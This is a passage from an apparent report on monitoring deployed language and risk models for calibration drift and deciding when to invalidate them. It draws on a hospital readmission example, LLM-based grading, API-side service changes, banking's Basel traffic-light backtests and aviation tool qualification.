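A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer, but free text needs a grader to decide whether, for example, "heart attack" matches "myocardial infarction". For thousands of answers, the grader is usually another language model. Nakkiran and colleagues used one to extract and group answers for most of their non-mathematical questions. If such a grader treats two names for one disease as different answers, it lowers both the measured agreement among answers and the measured accuracy.

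Suppose the hospital's grader wrongly rejects 5% of right diagnoses and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones. If e is the true error rate, the grader reports

0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.80 × e = 0.05 + 0.75e

A perfectly calibrated model with a true error rate of 12% then appears to have an error rate of 14%. Its O/E is 14/12 = 1.17, so the grader's errors alone put it outside the band. At a true error rate of 40%, the grader's errors lower the measured rate to 35%.

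The hospital can reverse the formula, e = (reported rate − 0.05) / 0.75, if people check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers to estimate the grader's two error rates. The hospital has to repeat this check because the grader can change too. If an update makes the grader reject 8% of right answers instead of 5%, the uncorrected O/E rises from 1.17 to 1.39 even though the model and the letters have not changed.

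### Differences between tasks

Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one of their tests, a model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability, so the test needs no grader. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the five models marketed as reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

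Because of this pattern, calibration depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the hospital's model is 90% confident on easy letters and wrong on 4% of them, but 80% confident on hard letters and wrong on 40%. If a fifth of the letters are hard, the hospital expects 12% errors and gets 11.2%, an O/E of 0.93. If two fifths are hard, it expects 14% and gets 18.4%, an O/E of 1.31. The declared band should therefore specify the task and, if possible, the share of difficult cases.

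Brier scores vary widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Five models scored above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing among four options with 25% confidence.

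That comparison is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. Even a calibrated model can do worse than 0.1875. But no calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows serious miscalibration. The score also depends on how the benchmark treats refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each one with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. A hospital likewise has to decide how to score letters that produce no usable answer.

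*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories and found that 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a confidence of about 80 or more. This figure alone doesn't measure calibration. A model that answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong is calibrated, even though all its wrong answers have high confidence. The stronger evidence of miscalibration is that models with confidences of 90 to 100% were right far less often than that.

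Stated confidence can be better calibrated than a score from a model built to produce probabilities. Roitman calls stated confidence "notoriously poorly calibrated" and argues for specialised decision models partly on that ground. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that the commercial decision model Jev had a median ECE of 0.157 across tasks, which was better than the stated confidence of 16 language models but worse than that of three recent Claude models, which had medians between 0.066 and 0.075.

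### The effect of post-training

A base model learns only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or teaches it to reason, but often damages its calibration. This effect has been known since GPT-4. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models of various sizes and found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained versions were overconfident. In one family, fine-tuning on example answers did little harm to calibration, but later training on preferences between answers caused significant miscalibration.

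One proposed explanation for the good calibration of base models is that ordinary training should correct miscalibration. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to certain questions agree, but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer slightly less probability would improve the model's predictions of text, so training should already have made this correction. The argument requires the model to have information about its likely answers before it starts to write. This condition fails when the model reasons at length before answering, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right even when many attempts disagreed with it.

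Ma and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. This reward is highest when the model always produces one correct answer, and it gives no credit for keeping probability on alternatives. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also attributes worse calibration to rewarding correctness alone.

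Post-training doesn't inevitably damage calibration. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of the usual training. Recent Claude models also have fairly well calibrated stated confidence after post-training. These results don't contradict those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured only agreement, not stated confidence.

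Post-training can also change where in a response a confidence signal is useful. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one model in three ways. After reinforcement learning, token confidence before the model began to reason ranked problems worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.32. But keeping only the 10% of finished attempts with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. These results are about ranking, not calibration, but they give an operator reason to treat every newly trained version as a different model and check its calibration separately.

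### What can change behind an API

An API name such as "latest" may point to a new model overnight. Even if the model stays the same, the provider may change the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text. Prompts can affect confidence directly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. If the model answers from retrieved documents, a new search index can also change its answers.

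Other changes affect the computation. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes its token probabilities. Routing sends each request to one of many servers, which may differ in hardware or settings.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of such problems in its Claude models.

| Fault | Start | Fix | What went wrong |
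|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | 4 to 18 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | The system sometimes dropped the most probable token |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

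The token-selection fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic put a workaround in place. Some parts of the system calculated probabilities with 16 bits and others with 32, so their results could differ on which token was most probable, and the system could drop that token. In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This second fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

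Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

The routing fault was hard to find at first, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model answers 80% of them correctly on the right server but only 40% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.3 points. Even with 62,500 questions, the drop would be only two standard deviations. If 16% of requests were misrouted, accuracy would fall by 6.4 points, which is easy to detect if the test uses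 the same routing as customers do. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic announced on 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025, a series of public status notices). It did not report whether the faults affected calibration. The corrupted output came from an error in token probabilities, since the system gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. It is unknown whether stated confidence fell along with the quality of the answers.

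A similar case followed in 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
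- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of answers. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The API was unaffected, and a customer who tested the model through it would have found nothing wrong, so an operator has to test the whole product its staff use. The change in effort could plausibly have affected calibration as well as quality, because in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.121 at high effort.

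### Detecting a changed model from outside

A customer can't inspect the provider's servers but can send the same questions regularly and compare the answers. The hospital might keep 500 old letters whose diagnoses are known and send them every week with the same prompt and settings.

Some results will differ even if nothing has changed, because the model draws its tokens at random. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a median of 13% of coding tasks switched between pass and fail when researchers ran the same system again. At that rate, 65 of the hospital's 500 letters would switch, about half in each direction. The net change has a standard deviation of √65, or about 8 letters, so a net loss of more than 16 is evidence that the model has become worse.

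Counting only the net loss can miss a real change. A new model might fail on 40 letters that the old one got right and succeed on 40 that the old one got wrong. The number of right answers would be the same, but 80 letters would have switched instead of 65. To recognise this as unusual, the hospital has to know how many letters switch when the system has not changed, which it can measure by running the probes twice on the first day.

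A two-sample test compares the model's answers from two periods, so the hospital can run it without knowing the correct diagnosis. Suppose the hospital sends one ambiguous letter 200 times in January and 200 times in February, and the model answers "pneumonia" 120 times in January and 90 times in February. The hospital can divide all 400 answers at random into two groups of 200 and record the difference in the number of "pneumonia" answers. If it repeats the random division many times, only about 0.4% of the divisions will give a difference at least as large as the one between January and February. To repeat the test every week, the hospital needs a sequential method such as an e-process.

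Neither method is good at finding a fault that affects few requests. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the hospital needs 373 independent probes for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted, and one strange answer would be hard to notice. Each probe should also start a separate session, because with sticky routing, 200 messages in one session may test only one server.

Version pinning means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of the newest one. It lets the operator check a new version before switching to it, but the service can still change while the version stays the same. Anthropic's faults, for example, affected existing models without a version change. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the model and provider, the sampling and routing settings, and the versions of tools and data. If the operator can't verify one of these, such as which provider actually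 ran the model, they should record it as unverified.

### Changed answers and lost calibration

A change in the answers is a reason to check calibration but doesn't prove that calibration is worse. An update might cut the hospital's error rate from 12% to 8% and raise average confidence from 88% to 92%. Any two-sample test with enough data would detect the change, but O/E would stay at 1.

Calibration can also fail when the model's answers stay the same. A model that names the holder of a public office with 95% confidence becomes wrong when an election replaces that person, but comparing its answers to fixed probes over time won't reveal the error. The correct answers used to grade the probes need to be kept up to date, and the hospital still has to grade a random sample of current letters, because 500 old ones can't represent a new disease or a new style of writing.

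In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) tested a monitor that ignores harmless changes. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system finds. Their system returns a set of possible answers, which counts as a miss if it doesn't contain the right one. The system uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from questions with known answers. For a target miss rate of 10%, the operator might score the right answers to 100 such questions, with lower scores for answers that fit better, and take the 91st lowest score as the threshold. The set for a new question contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

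The 100 questions may be unusually easy, so the true miss rate can exceed 10%. Dubey and Huo therefore calculate an upper bound on it, called the allowance, which is 17.5% in this example and would be about 12% with 1,000 questions. An e-process then tests whether the system's miss rate exceeds the allowance.

The researchers replayed stored scores from Qwen2.5, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with ten options. After 500 questions, most runs switched to a single subject, such as history. A separate audit had determined which switches were harmful, meaning that they would push misses above the allowance. With a total false-alarm budget of 5%, the monitor gave an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 harmful runs. It gave no alarms in the 192 harmless runs, the 30 runs without a switch, or the 18 runs that the audit couldn't classify.

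The separation was this clean partly because the harmful changes were large. In artificial data with an allowed miss rate of 10%, the monitor detected a miss rate of 14.6% in about 99% of runs, but a rate of 12.3% in only 60%. Dubey and Huo also altered the scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. Their monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs for each alteration, while a test for any change in the scores raised one in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs.

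The study also shows why an operator shouldn't carry a threshold over to a new model. When a smaller Qwen model replaced the original, the old threshold gave a miss rate of 15.4%, compared with 8.9% for a threshold set using fresh questions. The allowance in this test was 17.5%, so the higher miss rate would not normally have caused an alarm, even though it was well above the 10% target.

Dubey and Huo let the operator replace the model as often as necessary without restarting the monitor, provided the operator chooses each new version before drawing the questions that will set its threshold. Every attempted replacement, including those later discarded, has to use part of a single shared error budget.

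The guarantee covers answers chosen from a fixed list, not free text, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's diagnoses unless the model chose them from a list. It also requires the correct answer to every question that the monitor uses. It limits the average miss rate but doesn't show that each stated confidence is right.

### Calibrating an agent

"Calibration" can have a different meaning for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Liu and colleagues use "agent calibration" to mean checking and adjusting an agent until it meets the requirements of the place where it will work, and they explicitly distinguish this from probability calibration. Their requirements include access to the right tools, correct professional formats and acceptance by the intended users. In a test with 60 synthetic financial records, five passed a check of the numbers but failed the full reporting requirements.

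An agent could pass such an assessment without producing any probabilities, or fail it despite well calibrated confidences because it can't reach a database. Liu and colleagues also keep "unknown" and "not run" separate from "fail", a distinction that matters for a calibration band too. In one of their tests, usage limits interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. An operator who counted those interruptions as wrong answers would mistake them for evidence that the model was badly overconfident.

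## When an alarm becomes an invalidation

Suppose 236 of the hospital's March patients return within 30 days, an O/E of 1.18. The monthly check raises an alarm, but staff go on using the predictions until a rule requires them to stop or a person tells them to. An invalidation is the recorded decision that staff may no longer rely on the model's outputs for a stated use, in this case planning phone calls after discharge.

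Under the hospital's declaration, staff must go back to the old discharge checklist when the model leaves its band. The declaration doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to conclude that it has done so, or who decides. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that this gap is common, because much AI governance ends with a report or a dashboard and gives little guidance on whether the system should stay in use.

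### The parts of a decision rule

The hospital could fill the gap like this:

| Part | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Warning limit | One month with O/E outside 0.85 to 1.15: an analyst checks the data |
| Action limit | One month with O/E below 0.75 or above 1.27: use of the model stops |
| Persistence | Two warnings within three months also stop use |
| Minimum evidence | 200 expected events, with complete outcomes |
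| Severity | Determines how fast staff act and whom they inform |
| Who decides | A senior doctor who did not build or buy the model |
| Automatic or not | Use stops automatically, and the doctor can restore it by recording a reason |

The minimum keeps small samples, in which O/E varies widely by chance, from triggering a decision.

An automatic stop is fast, and nobody can delay it by arguing. But only a person can recognise some false alarms, such as an O/E of 0.80 that arose because coders missed one return in five. Stopping first and reviewing afterwards makes sense for this hospital because the checklist is a safe alternative. If stopping were dangerous, the review would have to come first.

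Nobody who gains from keeping the model should decide whether an alarm invalidates it. *Market Risks, Internal Models, and Optimal Regulation* analyses this conflict of interest in banks. A lower risk estimate from a bank's own model reduces the capital the bank must hold, so its managers may want to manipulate the model.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes triage as separating false positives from real incidents and giving each incident a severity level. It notes that AI has no standard classification for this, and that a large number of alerts can overload the people who check them. Monitors also miss incidents. In one study it cites, of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. A nurse who thinks the predictions look wrong should therefore be able to start the same review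 that an alarm would.

### One breach or two

The simplest rule invalidates the model after one month outside the band. A more patient rule waits for two breaches within three months. If p is the chance of a breach in any month, and months are independent, the average wait is 1/p months for the first rule and

(1 + p(2 − p)) / (p²(2 − p))

months for the second. A calibrated model has p = 0.025, which gives 40 months and about 850 months. At a true O/E of 1.20, p is 0.75, and the waits are 1.3 and 2.8 months. The last column below adds the action limit from the hospital's rule.

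| True O/E | One breach | Two breaches in three months | Two in three, or one month below 0.75 or above 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40 months | 850 | 780 |
| 1.08 | 7 | 31 | 29 |
| 1.15 | 2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.20 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The hospital has to add the 30 days it waits for outcomes. The calibrated model's 40 months is half the figure given for the monthly check earlier, because this rule counts breaches of either limit.)

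Under the one-breach rule, the hospital would withdraw a calibrated model about every three years, and one with a harmless O/E of 1.08 about every seven months. If the old checklist prevents no returns, going back to it costs the hospital the £12,000 a month that, according to the earlier figures, it saves by phoning everybody. If each review takes two months, a false invalidation costs £24,000. For a calibrated model, that averages £600 a month under the one-breach rule and £28 a month under the two-breach rule.

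The two-breach rule is slower when the model really has failed. After a jump in O/E to 1.50, the extra month costs £56,000. On these figures, the one-breach rule is cheaper only if such jumps happen more often than about once every eight years. Adding the action limit removes nearly all of this delay and hardly increases false invalidations. At an O/E of 1.20, the combined rule is still about a month slower than the one-breach rule, and that delay costs the hospital about £8,500 each time.

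These numbers overstate the protection that persistence gives if the cause of a breach lasts more than a month. A six-week outbreak could push two consecutive months over the limit, and the hospital would then count one event twice.

### The traffic-light test for banks

Banks have used a rule of this kind since the 1990s. A bank must hold capital against trading losses, and supervisors may let it calculate the amount with its own model. The model estimates value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of days. With a 99% VaR, that share is 1%, or 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. Dividing the year's exceptions by 2.5 gives the ratio of observed to expected exceptions (O/E), so counting exceptions is a way to check calibration, although VaR models are statistical and need not involve AI.

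The rule dates from the 1996 *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors. The committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, keeps the zones but calls the yellow one amber.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | O/E | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1.6 | 1.50 |
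| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2.0 to 3.6 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.0 or more | 2.00 |

The bank multiplies its model's risk figure by the number in the last column, so a bank with a worse record must hold more capital. In 1996 the multipliers ran from 3 to 4, in the same proportions to one another as those in the table.

The error rates follow from the binomial distribution. If each day has a probability p of an exception and days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

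P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The model stays green if k is 4 or less.

| Exceptions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, p = 1% | 8.1% | 20.5% | 25.7% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 89.2% |
| 98% coverage, p = 2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 14.0% | 17.7% | 43.9% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but stays green about 44% of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for worse models too:

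| True coverage | True O/E | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 2 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 3 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low. Raising the cutoff from five exceptions to seven would reduce false rejections from 10.8% to 1.4%, but a model with 97% coverage would then pass 37.5% of the time instead of 12.8%. The committee gives this as its reason for having three zones.

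These rates apply to one test, but supervisors repeat it every quarter, counting exceptions over the latest twelve months. Over three years, a correct model therefore has at least a 29% chance (1 − 0.892³) of leaving the green zone at some point.

### What happens in each zone

In the yellow zone, the 1996 text presumes that the multiplier will rise unless the bank can show that the increase isn't warranted. The bank has to explain every exception, and the supervisor weighs the explanations:

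- The bank's systems reported positions wrongly or calculated volatility incorrectly. This is the most serious kind of problem. The multiplier should rise, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider banning the model.
- The model is too imprecise for some products. Every model has this problem to some extent, but the multiplier should rise if one bank's model has it more than others.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way that past data did not predict. Even a good model will have such exceptions.
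- The bank changed its positions during the day, after the model had made its estimate. This need not be the model's fault, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

Under the 1996 text, the multiplier should rise automatically in the red zone, and work on the model should begin at once. The current text also allows the supervisor to ban the model.

The increases roughly correct for the model's apparent error while the bank continues to use it. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and in a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th. Raising the multiplier by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70, therefore brings the capital back to about what a correct model would require.

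### When a trading desk loses its model

The newer rules also test each trading desk separately, and failing the test invalidates the desk's internal model for capital purposes. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in twelve months must stop using its model to calculate capital and switch to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators.

A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions on the first test and 6.25 on the second. A desk loses its model only when it has about five times that many, so a correct model almost never fails by chance. But a desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days has a 52% chance of passing the first test. This is guarded rejection with a very wide guard band. If the hospital waited for an O/E of 5, it would keep using the model until half of its patients were returning.

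Each desk also has to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which compares the daily profit or loss calculated by the risk model with that calculated by the bank's main pricing systems. The desk can no longer use its model if the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, or if their distributions differ by more than 0.12 on a standard measure. To use the model again, it must reach a correlation above 0.80 and a difference below 0.09, and meet the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. The gap between the two sets of limits prevents small fluctuations from repeatedly changing whether a desk can use its model.

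Panayiotis Dionysopoulos of ISDA, a derivatives trade association, told Markets Media that regulators had not properly tested the attribution framework and that it could fail sound models. Evidence from practice is still limited. According to A-Team Insight, Japan adopted the new rules in March 2024 and the EU has set a start date of 1 January 2027. The European Commission expects the UK to apply the internal-model rules from 2028.

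### Overriding the rule in March 2020

The covid-19 crash tested the older version of the traffic-light rule. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that nine large US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each in the first quarter of 2020, compared with about 0.6 expected from a correct model. Without intervention, the multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to banks' capital requirements for market risk, about 9% of the resulting total, when regulators wanted banks to keep lending.

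US regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its value at the end of 2019. After collecting more data, they excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, attributing most of them to month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

Abboud and colleagues, who work for the Federal Reserve, support the decision by comparing the banks' models with six standard VaR models run on a simple portfolio of shares and bonds. The best standard model had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11. The banks' models did about as well as the best one, even though their portfolios were much more complicated, which suggests that the market was the main cause of the exceptions. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which may have reduced their exceptions.

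This was a good reason not to punish the banks, but it doesn't show that their models' estimates were right. Losses exceeded a supposed 1% limit about ten times as often as they should have. A hospital in a similar situation has to decide whether its predictions are still safe to use, and it can't decide that by showing that no other model would have done better. If an epidemic pushes O/E to 1.50, patients who need a home visit will get only a phone call, whoever is to blame.

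Overrides also need limits, or people will use them to excuse every failure. The Basel text reserves its override for extraordinary, systemic circumstances. One possible response is to let desks keep their models but require them to account for the new conditions as quickly as practicable. Under an EU regulation on EUR-Lex, a sudden rise in volatility alone may not be enough to justify an exemption. The hospital could similarly require the doctor who restores the model to record a reason and an end date.

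### What carries over from banking

The three zones carry over well, and so does placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using the model, but Basel's statistical limits need adjusting. Yellow begins where the cumulative probability for a correct model reaches 95%, and red where it reaches 99.99%. For the hospital's monthly count, those points are 222 and about 251 returns, or O/E ratios of 1.11 and about 1.25. Yellow would begin inside the hospital's band, because the Basel test checks for perfect calibration and the band allows some deviation.

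The test also counts only unexpectedly large losses, so a bank whose model greatly overestimates risk stays in the green zone. A calibration band also needs a lower limit, because a hospital model that overestimates risk wastes nurses' time.

Banks learn the outcome the next day, and their daily VaR estimates don't change the market the way treatment changes a patient's outcome. Regulators have already specified a fallback for banks, while many AI operators would have to design their own. A bank can also cover some of a model's error by holding more capital, but a hospital can't add a general reserve that protects a patient whose predicted risk is too low.

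### Invalidation without an alarm

A monitor provides evidence about the model, patients and records that produced its data. If one of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply, and waiting for an alarm means relying on untested predictions in the meantime. The hospital can list the events that suspend its approval:

| Trigger | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Model update | The new version has no approval until it passes its own check |
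| New population | Approval for the medical wards doesn't extend to the maternity ward |
| Expired validation | Approval ends 12 months after the last full check |
| Missing monitoring data | A month without a valid O/E counts as a breach |

The expiry date catches slow changes and forgotten models. Without it, a hospital that never did its annual check could keep using the model indefinitely.

The last rule, that missing data counts as an exception, comes from banking. If a bank can't calculate its VaR or its profit and loss for a day, the Basel Committee counts that day as an exception. Otherwise, a bank could improve its record by losing the data from its worst days. Under the hospital's persistence rule, two months of missing data within three months would stop use of the model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with its predictions. The record should give missing data as the reason,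 so that nobody later mistakes the stop for evidence of miscalibration.

### Should a change invalidate by default?

Aviation has a stricter tradition. Engineers use software tools to build and check aircraft software, and a standard called DO-330 governs when they may trust a tool's results. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises its three cases:

- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged, the qualification remains valid.
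- If only the environment has changed, the qualification remains valid if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply. In Zietsman's words, "the default is invalidation".
- If the tool itself has changed, engineers must requalify it. An impact analysis determines how much of the earlier evidence they can keep.

The importance of a change depends on whether it affects how the tool's outputs relate to what they need to establish, not on its apparent size. The same principle applies to calibration, as the seemingly minor mammography update described earlier shows.

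The argument for this default is that the operator knows about the change and can test its effects, while patients can't. If the model stays valid until somebody proves harm, the proof has to come from outcomes observed after staff have acted on the predictions. Zietsman applies the principle to documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts, so extending it to a model's calibration is a further analogy. He also notes that aviation's certification methods fail for AI systems whose behaviour engineers can't trace to written requirements.

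The main objection is the time a complete new check takes. The hospital needs about ten weeks of discharges before a calibrated model is likely to pass guarded acceptance, plus 30 days for the last outcomes, for a total of about 14 weeks. If its record system changes every quarter and each change requires a complete new check, the model will never be valid. An organisation that rents a language model could face changes even more often.

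Expensive checks can also make operators give up their own models. *Barclays and HSBC opt for FRTB internal models*, a Risk.net article on the new trading rules, describes the two as only the sixth and seventh banks still pursuing internal models, amid an "industry-wide retreat" to the cheaper standardised method.

The hospital can save effort by matching the check to the change. After a software update, it can run 5,000 stored patient records through the old and new versions in an afternoon. If the predictions are identical, the update hasn't affected how the model processes those records, and the earlier evidence about its outputs still applies. This check wouldn't be enough for a new ward, or for an update that changes how staff enter data, because either could change how inputs relate to outcomes.

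It can also agree on the checks in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues describe predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer states which changes it expects to make, how it will validate each one, and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. With such a plan, invalidation by default seems workable for changes that could plausibly affect calibration. Applying it to every change would probably discourage staff from reporting changes.

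### Grading severity

After finding a problem, an operator has to decide how urgently to act. The working group behind Rotalinti and colleagues' review, hosted by the UK medicines regulator, grades drift by four characteristics.

The first consideration is how fast the change happened and in which direction, as an unexpected improvement also deserves investigation. The second is its size, which an operator can measure as a calibration error or as the number of patients who would receive different care. The group recommends setting thresholds for warning and action in advance, but gives no general values because a small error can matter more in one use than a large one in another. Clinical and technical experts then look for the cause. The last consideration is impact, which includes harm to patients, effects on particular groups, legal and data protection duties, and disruption to the operator's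 work.

Here is how the hospital might grade two changes:

| | New policy of earlier discharge | Gradually ageing patients |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within days | Over several years |
| Size | O/E rises from 1.00 to 1.50 | O/E rises from 1.00 to 1.12 |
| Cause | Patients go home less fully recovered | More patients are frail |
| Impact | Patients who need visits get phone calls | Phoning is still the best choice |
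| Response | Suspend the model and investigate at once | Monitor more closely and plan a recalibration |

The group suggests, for example, that temporary suspension may be appropriate for a sudden, large drift in a system used for diagnosis or triage, and closer monitoring for a small, gradual drift in one used for screening or decision support.

The grades help the hospital decide how fast to act, but they shouldn't be used to change the band. If an ageing patient population eventually raises the true O/E to 1.20, the model is outside its limits, even if the change was slow and everyone understands the cause. A small overall change can also be serious for one group. The O/E of 1.12 might combine 1.08 for most patients with 1.50 for those aged 80 and over, and the hospital would then have reason to stop using the predictions for the older patients while keeping them for everyone else.

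## What operators do with the model and its past outputs

Suppose the hospital's true O/E jumps to 1.50 on 1 March. The check on 30 April finds 300 returns among March's patients instead of the predicted 200. That is beyond the action limit, so staff stop relying on the predictions. Patients still go home every day, so the hospital immediately needs another way to plan their follow-up. It also has to decide what to do about the predictions it has already used.

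### Containment

An invalid model can still be better than whatever replaces it. The table gives the expected cost per patient at the prices assumed earlier, if the old discharge checklist prevents no returns.

| True O/E | Keep phoning everybody | Checklist only | Visit everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | £286 | £280 | £322 |
| 1.00 | £394 | £400 | £406 |
| 1.50 | £574 | £600 | £546 |

Going back to the checklist saves money if the model predicts too many returns, but not if it predicts too few. At an O/E of 1.50, the checklist costs £52,000 a month more than phoning everybody, which the invalid model recommends. The hospital should then visit everybody, or keep phoning them if it has too few nurses. Its declaration named only one fallback and should have named one for each direction of error.

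Operators can keep the model in service with a warning if the person who reads the warning can act on it. A doctor who learns that the true risk is probably about 15%, not 10%, can allow for the difference. A vague notice that the model is under review doesn't help the doctor much, and no warning helps a program that builds a phone list from the predictions, because it can't make that adjustment.

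The hospital can also restrict the model to patient groups for which it still works, for example by withdrawing its predictions only for patients aged 80 and over. This is safe only if the hospital has enough outcomes from the other patients to show that the model still works for them, and the cause of the problem is unlikely to spread. For example, a software update may bring a fault in one ward's equipment to another ward.

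Sending cases to people takes staff time, and people may judge the risk no better than the model did. A simpler model is easier to check, but it can be badly calibrated too, as the original EuroSCORE was by 2011.

Rolling back to the previous version helps if the new version caused the problem, as when Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort in Claude Code. If the patients have changed, the previous version is probably wrong too, and it may be worse because its data are older.

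Switching a model off makes sense when its errors get in the way of care. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model that its operators temporarily disabled after its alerts rose by 43% early in the covid-19 pandemic. Switching a model off is more dangerous if staff have stopped doing the checks it replaced, because then nobody is looking for the patients it used to find.

### Counting the outputs in doubt

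February's check was the last one the hospital's model passed, so every prediction since 1 March is in doubt. That makes 4,000, half from March and half from April, when the hospital was still waiting for March's outcomes. The number depends mostly on how often the hospital checks:

| Time between checks | Predictions in doubt when a check fails |
|---|---|
| One week | about 2,500 |
| One month | 4,000 |
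| Three months | 8,000 |
| One year | 26,000 |

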